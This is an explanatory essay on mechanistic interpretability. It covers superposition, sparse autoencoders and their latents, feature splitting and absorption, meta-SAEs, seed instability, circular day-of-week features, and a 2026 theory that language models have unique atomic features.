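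Superposition means storing more features in a vector than the vector has dimensions. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so if a vector of 512 numbers stores more than 512 features, their directions can't all be perpendicular. The simplest case has two features and one number. Suppose the number is +1 when a text is in Arabic and −1 when it is a DNA sequence. To recover the features, a network can apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU of the number gives the strength of ARABIC, and ReLU of minus the number gives the strength of DNA. If a text contained both, +1 and −1 would cancel and the network would detect neither, but this causes few errors if such texts are rare.

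With more dimensions, the directions can be nearly perpendicular, so each feature interferes only slightly with the others. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze lists of invented feature strengths into fewer numbers and then restore them:

**h** = *W***x** and **x**′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**)

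Here **x** is the original list, **h** is the compressed vector and **x**′ is the restored list. Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, and **b** is a list of learned constants. One experiment compressed five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

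Superposition would explain why neurons, the individual numbers in certain layers, often respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The toy-network experiments show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues chose those features in advance, so the experiments don't show that a real language model has a definite list of features to store.

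### What counts as a feature

Elhage and colleagues could not find a definition of "feature" that satisfied them, and considered three:

- A feature is any function of the input. CAT and CAR are then features, but so are CAT + CAR and CAT − CAR, which look like mixtures.
- A feature is a property that people can understand. This excludes anything a network discovers before we do, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold.
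- A feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large neural network would reliably devote a neuron.

They wrote the paper with the third definition in mind, although they called it slightly circular and preferred not to commit to it. That definition probably excludes KESS, which would be of little use to any network. But it doesn't require features to be atomic, since a large enough network might have neurons for DOG, GREYHOUND and GREYHOUND ON A RACETRACK.

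Bricken and colleagues later trained networks in which only one neuron at a time could be active, which rules out superposition, and found that the neurons still responded to mixtures of features. They explain this with a network that has a single on/off neuron. The texts come in four equally common types, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts the right word for A and otherwise gives each of the other three words a probability of one third. Its average loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two types of text.

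A defender of the third definition can correctly say that a larger network would have a neuron for each of four types of text. But if there are always more types than neurons, no network is large enough to have a neuron for every feature.

### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for features among directions instead of neurons, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list, and each entry in the list is a latent. (They call the latents "features", but whether a latent is a feature of the model is what we want to find out.) An SAE has two steps:

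*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · (**x** − **b**) + *c*ᵢ)

**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

The first step calculates the strength *f*ᵢ of each latent. It subtracts a constant vector **b** from the activation vector **x**, measures how far the result points along a detecting direction **e**ᵢ, adds a constant *c*ᵢ and replaces negative results with zero. The second step builds a copy **x̂** of the activation vector by adding up the latents' directions **d**ᵢ, each of length 1, in those strengths. Training adjusts all the directions and constants to reduce this quantity:

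‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the vector and its copy. The second is a penalty on the strengths, weighted by the number λ.

Reducing one term often increases the other. Suppose λ is 1 and a latent could improve the copy slightly with a strength of 0.2. Including it would reduce the squared error by 0.04 but add 0.2 to the penalty, so training tends to leave it out. A smaller λ gives more accurate copies but more active latents. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory single measure of how well an SAE was working, so they relied on a mixture of signs, including whether the latents made sense to them.

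The penalty also affects whether latents are simple. In the earlier example of the vector (3, 4), MALE has strength 3 and MONARCH has strength 4, so using both latents gives a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. A single latent for KING, with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5, gives the same vector with a penalty of only 5. So if kings are common enough and the list has room, training favours a latent for the compound over latents for its parts.

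### From one base64 latent to many

The language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* had one layer, with 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and studied the one with 4,096 latents most closely. In that SAE, 168 latents were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active less than once in a million.

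Many of the remaining latents were much easier to interpret than neurons. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text that activated one latent, and 98% of the text that activated it strongly. One member of the team scored a small sample of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable, and the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

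Bricken and colleagues also checked whether the language model used these directions. When they replaced the activation vectors with the SAE's copies, the model kept 79% of the benefit it got from that layer, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary. When they fixed a latent at a high strength, the model produced text that fitted their interpretation of it. Latents from a model with shuffled weights mostly responded to single words or made little sense, so the original model's interpretable latents don't simply reflect the training text.

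Larger dictionaries divided the same territory more finely, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their main example is base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols:

| Dictionary size | Latents for base64 |
|---|---|
| 512 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 3 |
| 16,384 | many more |

Of the three latents in the middle row, one responds mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. This distinction is useful because the model reads text in units called tokens, and neighbouring digits usually form one token. A token with a single digit is therefore unlikely to be followed by another digit. Bricken and colleagues could not explain the third latent until they decoded some of the strings and found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

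"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that there is "some idealized set of features" that an SAE with unlimited room would find. A small dictionary would then summarise these "true features". In support of this, latents from the same split have similar directions, and the finer ones make more precise predictions. For example, a latent for "the" in mathematical writing predicts words such as "denominator", while a narrower one for "the" in writing about machine learning predicts "dataset" and "classifier". Experiments in 2024 and 2025 tested whether splitting leads to a single final set.

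If splitting did come to an end, the final latents would be the leaves of a taxonomy. Splitting goes from BASE64 to DIGIT IN BASE64, as a taxonomy goes from DOG to GREYHOUND. Like GREYHOUND, DIGIT IN BASE64 is atomic only if "or" is the only operation allowed for combining concepts. The splits also didn't form a neat tree, because latents in a smaller dictionary could merge as well as divide in a larger one.

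Bricken and colleagues worried that some features might need more than one dimension. An SAE could split such a feature into ever smaller pieces without reaching a natural end, in which case there might be no correct number of features to find.

Bricken and colleagues were also surprised by how many latents combined a word with a context. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for "the". The penalty may be partly responsible, as it was for KING, and a better method might find THE and PHYSICS separately. But they suspect that the model itself sometimes treats the combination as a unit. If the model only added THE to PHYSICS, it could only combine a preference for words that follow "the" with a preference for words that occur in physics. A separate direction for "the" in physics would let it predict more sharply which words come next, such as "Lagrangian". THE IN PHYSICS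 would then be a single component of the model, although we need two concepts to describe it.

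## Tests of whether learned features are atomic, 2024 and 2025

If Bricken and colleagues were right that language models have an idealised set of features, a long enough list of latents would completely describe a model. In an August 2024 essay on the "strong" feature hypothesis, Lewis Smith argued that this was probably too hopeful. Smith worked at Google DeepMind, but the essay gives his own views. He accepted that models represent many things as directions. The strong hypothesis adds that they represent everything this way and that each direction stands for something a person can understand. Some researchers hoped to make models safe by listing all the features and checking each one, which would require the strong hypothesis to be true.

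Smith's first objection is that there is no rule for deciding which concepts are simple. A model might recognise a dog and then work out the breed, or recognise the breed and conclude that it is a dog, and neither order makes DOG or GREYHOUND the simple concept. Training a larger SAE doesn't show which concepts are simple, because a large enough SAE could have a separate latent for every training example. Smith compares such an SAE to a character in a Borges story who gives every whole number its own name and can't understand why that is the opposite of a number system.

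He also argues that finding a feature for a concept only postpones the question of how the model understands it. Suppose we ask how a model recognises Arabic and learn that it has a latent for Arabic. We would still have to find out whether the latent responds only to the letters or also to grammar. In the same way, a chess player who pictures the board in her head still has to choose a move, and she would never move if every choice required another picture.

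Finally, a system can know something without having a feature for it. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls such knowledge tacit. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may choose one move over another because it searched many moves ahead and the chosen move led to better positions on average. The choice comes from the whole search, and perhaps no part of the program represents the reason for it.

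The point about postponement doesn't show that there are no atoms. Plato's elements had names but no account, and a direction could likewise be atomic even if we still had to explain what activates it and what it does. Tacit knowledge is a bigger threat, since it would be missing from any list of features. But AlphaZero's programmers wrote its search procedure, and Smith would be surprised to find such a literal search inside a language model.

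Smith wrote in a later review of his essay that he should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He now thinks the regress probably always ruled out the idea that models understand concepts by having a meaningful feature for each. He finds the claim that models work mainly with atomic directions, whether or not these mean anything to us, more defensible, but he doubts that too.

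### Six atoms or nine compounds

Even if a model has atoms, an SAE may not find them. In Smith's example, a model has one direction for each of three colours (red, green and blue) and one for each of three shapes (circle, triangle and square). Every input has one colour and one shape. An SAE could have a latent for each of the six directions, or one for each of the nine combinations, such as BLUE SQUARE.

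If the directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the two lists compare as follows:

| | Latents | Active per input | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both lists allow perfect copies, so only the sparsity penalty separates them. It favours the nine compounds, just as it favoured a latent for KING over latents for MALE and MONARCH. The penalty favours BLUE SQUARE even if colour and shape are completely independent.

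The training objective penalises the latents that are active on an input, but not the total number of latents. Leibniz and Wierzbicka wanted the reverse, a short list of simple concepts from which they could build definitions as long as necessary. With ten colours and ten shapes, they would choose the 20 atoms, while an SAE with enough latents would do better on its objective with 100 compounds. If the training data contained no green triangles, the SAE with compounds would have no latent for one that appeared later.

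Bricken and colleagues had mostly described splitting as several narrower latents replacing one broad latent, as latents for individual breeds might replace DOG. BLUE SQUARE is different because it is a narrower version of both BLUE and SQUARE. If large SAEs learn compounds like this, some of their latents should resemble two or more latents in a smaller SAE.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

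In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such latents in real models. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. To test whether SAEs find such a set, they trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. They also used two of the SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemma 2 models, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

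Their first method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's copies of the activation vectors become more accurate, the latent contains information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the copies become less accurate, the smaller SAE already had the information and the copies now include it twice. For example, the copy for a blue square might have a BLUE strength of 2 instead of 1. They call this a reconstruction latent, and they can use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding it alongside them.

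Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so they used a shortcut. They count latent *i* of the larger SAE as novel if

max over *j* of cos(**d**ᵢ, **d**′ⱼ) < θ

where **d**ᵢ is its direction and the **d**′ⱼ are the directions in the smaller SAE. In other words, a latent is novel if even its closest counterpart points in a rather different direction. They set the threshold θ at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, after looking at which latents improved the copies.

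Leask and colleagues compared the two smallest SAEs for GPT-2 and found that 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one. Adding all of these novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The researchers could move step by step from the SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the others.

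This shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete. It can't show directly that the largest one is, but the errors give no sign that the SAEs were close to a complete list:

| Dictionary size | Average error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 35.2 |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 42.4 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 43.9 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 42.4 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 43.9 |

The line between novel and reconstruction latents is less clear-cut than it sounds, since the threshold for separating them had to be much lower for Gemma than for GPT-2. But some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, as expected from the example of the coloured shapes.

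### Taking Einstein apart

The second method tests whether latents are atomic. Each latent has a direction, which is a list of numbers like an activation vector, so we can train another SAE to write each direction as a sum of a few others. Leask and colleagues call this second SAE a meta-SAE and its latents meta-latents. They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. On average, four meta-latents were active for each direction.

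Many of the sums made sense:

| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | sports activities, sports leagues, activities and actions, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

To check that they weren't just picking out good examples, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. They gave it the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from a small SAE and retrained the detecting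 step, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse.

A meta-SAE can also show what happens when a latent splits. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (2024), an earlier forum post by three of the same researchers, gives an example. An SAE with 24,576 latents had one for the word "talk", which corresponded to a single meta-latent for talking and speaking. In an SAE twice as large, that latent split into seven. The latent for "talk" as a noun combined the same meta-latent with one for verbs used as nouns and one for conversations. The latent for "talk" at the start of a sentence combined the talking meta-latent with one for commands. This is very like definition by genus and difference, with TALK as the genus. The researchers attribute part of the pattern to training this meta-SAE on SAEs of eight sizes at once. Broad directions recur across the sizes, so a meta-latent for each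 of them is useful.

These results don't show that the meta-latents are atoms. In the forum post, the researchers say they wouldn't be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of a normal SAE of the same size. A meta-SAE with as many meta-latents as there are latents would learn the latents again. The meta-SAE also accounts for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so the sums are incomplete. The unexplained part of the Einstein latent might be specific to Einstein, or it might divide further.

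The sum for Einstein isn't a definition of him either. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, and starting with E is a property of Einstein's name. The meta-SAE associated Einstein with electricity, although he is better known for relativity, which is a rarer topic in the texts. Keeping track of spelling and common topics helps a model predict the next word, but few people would include them in the concept EINSTEIN.

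The overlap between EINSTEIN and GERMAN has another possible explanation. The forum post suggests that when a model processes a mention of Einstein, it probably also represents his being German and a physicist. Since these properties always accompany Einstein, the sparsest solution is a single latent whose direction includes them all. The latent would then be a sum, but the model might still have an atomic EINSTEIN component from which it infers GERMAN and PHYSICIST. This is the old difficulty of telling a concept's parts from its consequences. The researchers cite Laurence and Margolis on the containment and inferential models but don't choose between them. The meta-SAE therefore gives good evidence that SAE latents aren't atomic, but it doesn't show whether the model's own concept of Einstein has parts.

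If the meta-latents correspond to separate pieces of knowledge, changing one of them should change the model's predictions about only one property. The forum post reports a small test of this with Tokyo and Paris. Replacing the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent made GPT-2 favour France, French, Europe and the euro in sentences about Tokyo. Removing three of Tokyo's meta-latents and adding one that responds to features of words in Romance languages changed only the predicted language and currency, and GPT-2 still favoured Japan and Asia.

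The researchers could not produce other combinations, such as changing the language without also changing the currency. Adding a meta-latent for the letters "-us" made the model place Tokyo in France, which they could not satisfactorily explain. The test covered only a few cities and one small model. It shows that a latent can sometimes be usefully broken into parts, but not that those parts match the properties people would list.

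### A latent with exceptions

Sparsity can also distort a latent for a general property. Suppose an SAE has a latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should activate on "short". But the SAE can use one fewer active latent by including the direction for S in the latent for "short" and leaving the general latent inactive on that word. The general latent then means something like "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'".

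David Chanin and colleagues called this "absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It is harder to avoid than compounds such as BLUE SQUARE because it needs no extra latents. Replacing colours and shapes with their combinations increased the number of latents from six to nine. Here the number stays at two, because "short" always starts with S and the dictionary needs no latent for occurrences of "short" that don't.

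They chose first letters because there is no doubt about the right answers. *Tree SAE* (2026), which uses the same test, describes it roughly as follows:

1. Use words with known first letters to find the direction in the activation vectors that best shows whether a word starts with a given letter.
2. Find the latents that best detect the same letter.
3. Count the words on which these latents fail although the information is present in the vector.
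4. Check whether adding another latent to the detector improves it noticeably. If it does, the letter has split between several latents.

The improvement in step 4 must exceed 0.03 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the fraction of target words a detector finds with the fraction of its detections that are correct. Researchers can also set a stricter standard for step 3. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a word as fully absorbed only if all the main latents for its letter are practically inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the signal along the letter's direction.

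Chanin and colleagues applied the test to DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2. The latents that seemed to track first letters varied widely in accuracy, and no SAE did as well as the simple direction from step 1. The results were best with roughly 25 to 100 active latents. They also examined a case in which the general latent was inactive and found that the model got the first letter from the absorbing latent instead. Adjusting the SAE's settings helped, but it didn't remove the problem. (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg would later blame failures like these on too tight a limit on active latents.)

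Absorption is a problem when using a latent as a detector. A latent that seems to respond to lies, for example, might be inactive on a kind of lie that has its own latent. Absorption also means that we can't infer a latent's meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly, because the exceptions are in the texts that don't activate it.

### Nested dictionaries

In December 2024 researchers proposed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, as a way to keep general latents intact. A Matryoshka SAE has one list of latents but several nested dictionaries. The first might consist of the first 1,000 latents, the second of the first 4,000, and the third of all 16,000. Each dictionary has to copy the activation vector by itself, and training reduces the sum of their errors:

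*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + sparsity penalty

The example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose its vector is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for starting with S and one for everything else about the word. Suppose also that the latent for S is in the smallest dictionary and the latent for "short" is only in the larger ones.

In an ordinary SAE, absorption leaves the copy perfect and reduces the sum of the strengths from 2 to 1.41. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this lowers the loss by about 0.06. In the nested SAE, the smallest dictionary has no latent for "short". If its latent for S is active, the copy lacks one of the two directions and has a squared error of 1. If the latent is inactive, the copy lacks both and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error and lowers the penalty by only about 0.06, so training should keep the latent for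 S active. The latent for "short" then only has to supply the other direction.

The same arrangement can prevent compounds. If the smallest dictionary has exactly six latents for the coloured shapes, it will do best with one for each of the three colours and three shapes. The copies are then perfect, so further latents add little.

But this works because we chose the right number. If the smallest dictionary had room for one latent, and most of the squares in the data were blue, the best single direction would lie between BLUE and SQUARE. The researcher chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries, but the right sizes depend on how many atoms there are, which is what we wanted to find out. Nesting also favours concepts that are useful across many inputs, so the first latents should tend to be near the top of a tree of kinds. Such concepts may be simpler than the ones below them, as in the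 classical theory, but the fact that an SAE learns them first doesn't establish that.

### The same data with a different seed

If SAEs found a model's true features, the random numbers they start training from shouldn't matter much. A seed determines these numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seeds. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found similar disagreement across three language models, two training datasets and several SAE designs.

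TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* strongest latents on each input and set the rest to zero, depended more on the seed than SAEs with the penalty on strengths that Bricken and colleagues had used, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activation vectors, but not a universal list of the features a model uses.

Leask and colleagues reported a much higher figure. When they compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The results don't necessarily conflict, because GPT-2 Small is much smaller than Llama 3 8B and its SAEs used the more stable design. But neither figure can be taken as the share of features that SAEs find reliably.

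A low figure could also have either of two causes. The model may have a unique set of millions of atomic features, and each SAE may have room for only some of them, so that different seeds find different samples. Or there may be no unique set, because the same vectors can be divided in several equally good ways, as the four royal titles could be sorted into two pairs in several ways.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found some evidence for the second explanation. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear with a new seed. Stable latents contributed most, both to copying the vectors and to preserving the model's predictions. Unstable latents mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording. But in an artificial example with known features, different seeds could recover the same plane,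 or a similar space of few dimensions, while dividing it into latents differently. One seed might give a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another might give two diagonals. Both would describe the same plane correctly, so the plane would be stable across seeds, but there would be no particular reason to call any of the four directions an atom.

### Seven days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, had already argued that some features are planes rather than directions. On their definition, a feature with several dimensions is reducible if we can rotate and shift its space so that it separates into two parts, *a* and *b*, in one of these ways:

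- The parts are statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). Knowing one tells us nothing about the other. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The parts never occur together. Their example is the breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed.

A feature that doesn't separate in either way is irreducible. It is a kind of atom, but one that needs more than one number.

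Points on a circle are the simplest example. On a circle of radius 1, a point whose horizontal position is 1 must have a vertical position of 0, so the two positions aren't independent. Rotating the circle doesn't help because it looks the same from every angle. We also can't treat one position as absent whenever the other is present, since most points have some of both. Real data rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature came to separating in each way.

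They found candidate irreducible features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions. An SAE could reconstruct a circle with latents for two perpendicular directions, but both would usually be active, so the sparsity penalty favours many latents, each covering a small part of the circle. A single irreducible feature therefore shows up as a cluster of latents. This is the endless splitting that Bricken and colleagues had worried about.

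Of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, one contained the days of the week, one the months, and one the years of the twentieth century, each set arranged around a circle in the right order. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, by the measure of irreducibility.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers then changed the position on the circle to that of a different day or month and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the whole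 vector.

This is good evidence that the plane matters for the calculation, but weaker evidence that the plane is a single atom, because the definition depends only on statistics. Suppose a body of text mentions kings more often than queens, but princesses more often than princes. Sex and rank are not independent in that text, so a plane with one direction for each would fail the first test of separability, even if a model always used the two directions separately. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't account for interventions. They also don't know why they didn't find more features of this kind that made sense.

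If the circle represents time, points between Monday and Tuesday should correspond to times between them. The researchers found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B and two other models and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states.

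They reproduced the shifts but found them small. Stating the hour moved the vector for a day by at most about 6°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. They then moved the vector for a day up to halfway towards its neighbour and had the model predict when a train would leave. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the vector equally far in a direction off the circle, found by comparing early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside the circle.

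Making the day uncertain didn't fill the gaps between days either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors stayed near one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the choice became more even. In ordinary text, the surrounding words mostly shifted the vectors for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the vectors formed seven clusters, one for each day, with little between them.

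The results change what we should count, but they don't make the circle an accident. An SAE with seven latents, one for each day, would leave out little that the model seems to use, whereas any number of latents would be arbitrary on a continuous circle. The seven would still differ from the dog breeds in Engels's example, because their directions lie close to one plane and follow the order of the week around it. They also couldn't be independent in Wittgenstein's sense, because a day can't be both Monday and Tuesday. Days of the week are an easy case for separate states, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave tests of continuously varying concepts, such as colour, to later work.

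## The 2026 theory of atomic features and its rivals

SAEs of different sizes learn different latents, and sometimes a new random seed is enough to change many of them. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues at Cornell University argued that this variation doesn't count against the idea that a language model has a definite list of atomic features. In their view, a small SAE has room for only the most common atoms, so its latents will differ from a large SAE's even if the model has one fixed list. They developed this idea into a mathematical theory and tested its predictions.

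### What the theory assumes

The theory starts from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. If *f*(*x*) is the vector a model produces for a text *x*, the postulate is that for every text

*f*(*x*) = *z*₁(*x*)**a**₁ + *z*₂(*x*)**a**₂ + … + *z*ₘ(*x*)**a**ₘ, with *m* = *M*

Here the **a**s are *M* directions of length 1, and *z*₁(*x*) is the strength of the first feature in the text. There are three conditions:

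- No strength is negative.
- At most *K* strengths are above zero for any one text. Peng and colleagues call *K* the description length.
- Any 2*K* of the directions are clearly independent of one another. In symbols, ‖*A***v**‖ ≥ γ‖**v**‖ for every list of weights **v** with at most 2*K* nonzero entries, where *A***v** is the sum of the directions with those weights and γ is a fixed positive number.

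The third condition ensures that a vector determines its features. If two lists of strengths give the same vector, then the directions weighted by the difference between the lists add up to zero. Each list has at most *K* nonzero entries, so the difference has at most 2*K*, and by the third condition the difference must be zero. The two lists are therefore the same.

The condition also stops a list from containing both a compound and its parts. If MALE and MONARCH are perpendicular and KING points halfway between them, then MALE + MONARCH − √2 KING = 0. The condition rules out this equation whenever a text can have two or more features. So the list can contain MALE and MONARCH, or KING, but not all three, unless KING's direction is more than a mixture of the other two.

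### When the atoms are unique

The first theorem compares the atomic list with any other list that reproduces every vector exactly and meets the same conditions. Suppose the other list has *m* directions and uses at most *k* of them at once. If the features are "rich", in a sense explained below, the two lists must be identical apart from their order whenever one of these is true:

- *m* = *M* and *k* = *K*
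- *k* < *K*
- *m* < *M* and *k* < 2*K*

So no other list can describe every text with fewer than *K* features at a time, and a shorter list must use at least twice as many features for some texts. For almost every choice of directions, another theorem sets a much higher price for a shorter list. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a list with a tenth fewer directions would need more than 300 of them at once for some texts. (Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves and used AI to prove the general ones. They also provide versions that the proof-checking program Lean has verified.)

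The coloured shapes from Smith's essay show why a list might be unique. If the strengths of colour and shape vary from one input to another, the vectors for blue circles lie in the plane that contains BLUE and CIRCLE, and those for blue squares lie in the plane that contains BLUE and SQUARE. These planes meet only along BLUE. Another list that uses two directions at a time needs one pair of directions for each plane. By the third condition, two pairs with nothing in common would span planes that meet only at zero, so the pairs must share a direction, which has to be BLUE.

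This argument fails if the strengths never vary, as in Smith's original example, because a single direction for BLUE SQUARE can then reproduce every blue square. The richness assumption rules this out by requiring every set of *K* features to occur together in some texts, with strengths that vary too much to fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces.

That is a strong assumption, and exclusive colours violate it. If nothing can be both red and green, as in Wittgenstein's troubling example, no set containing both RED and GREEN occurs, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. But the argument about planes needed only blue circles and blue squares, so the colours and shapes can still be unique. Exclusive features therefore seem to be less of a problem for the theory than the wording of the theorem suggests.

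### Sidewalktrees

Real SAEs make errors and may have far fewer latents than the model has atoms. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let *p*ᵢ be the fraction of texts in which atom *i* is active, and put the atoms in order from most to least common. The tail mass *T*(*m*) is the sum of these fractions for every atom after the first *m*. An SAE with *m* latents is then certain to recover atom *i* if

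*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*)

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. To recover an atom is to have a latent that points in nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same texts. As *m* grows, the tail shrinks, so a larger SAE should keep the atoms that a smaller one found and add rarer ones. The theorem assumes that the SAE has the right limit on active latents and that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It also assumes that no atom occurs only in the company of some other atom. Exclusive colours pass this test easily, since GREEN is always absent when RED is present.

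Peng and colleagues illustrate the principle with a person who looks out of a window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". A vocabulary of "tree" and "sidewalk" is no larger, and it describes the lone tree in one word. So there is some pressure towards the simpler words, provided that trees sometimes appear without sidewalks.

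They suggest that this pressure may also explain why languages have words for so many of the same concepts. They list RED and GREEN among the concepts that essentially all languages have words for, but Warlpiri has no dedicated colour terms.

The theorem guarantees very little about real SAEs. For it to apply at *K* = 32, the lowest limit used in the experiments, an atom would have to be more common than the entire tail by a constant factor with more than 3,000 digits. A better proof might give a much smaller constant, and Peng and colleagues say that their bound is not tight. In simulations with 4,096 invented atoms, eight active at a time, about 95% of the latents in smaller SAEs had counterparts in every larger one. This suggests that the principle can hold in practice when the postulate is true. Testing whether the postulate is true of a language model requires experiments.

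### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which a search engine, for example, can compare with the vectors of other texts. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the vectors of about 90 million texts. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

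The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE will have matches in every larger one. At size 4,096, this was true of 72.6% of Gemini directions and 69.4% of Nemotron directions. The table also shows how many Gemini directions had a match in an SAE of the same size with a different seed:

| Size | Gemini, different seed | Gemini, all larger sizes | Nemotron, all larger sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
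| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. At the three sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen latent that persisted was more common than a randomly chosen one that didn't at least 80% of the time. But nearly half of the directions in the largest retrained SAE disappeared when only the seed changed, so the results leave open whether there is a fixed list of atoms beyond the common ones.

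The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts will share latents. Peng and colleagues compared five collections of texts, including one drawn from datasets that use Wikipedia and one from datasets that don't. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. As a baseline, they used principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At most 15% of those matched, with a median of 1%.

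The 15% is a weak baseline, because a small change in the data can rotate two principal components if the vectors vary about equally along both. Also, eight of the ten pairs of collections share at least one dataset. Still, many of the same directions turned up in quite different mixtures of texts.

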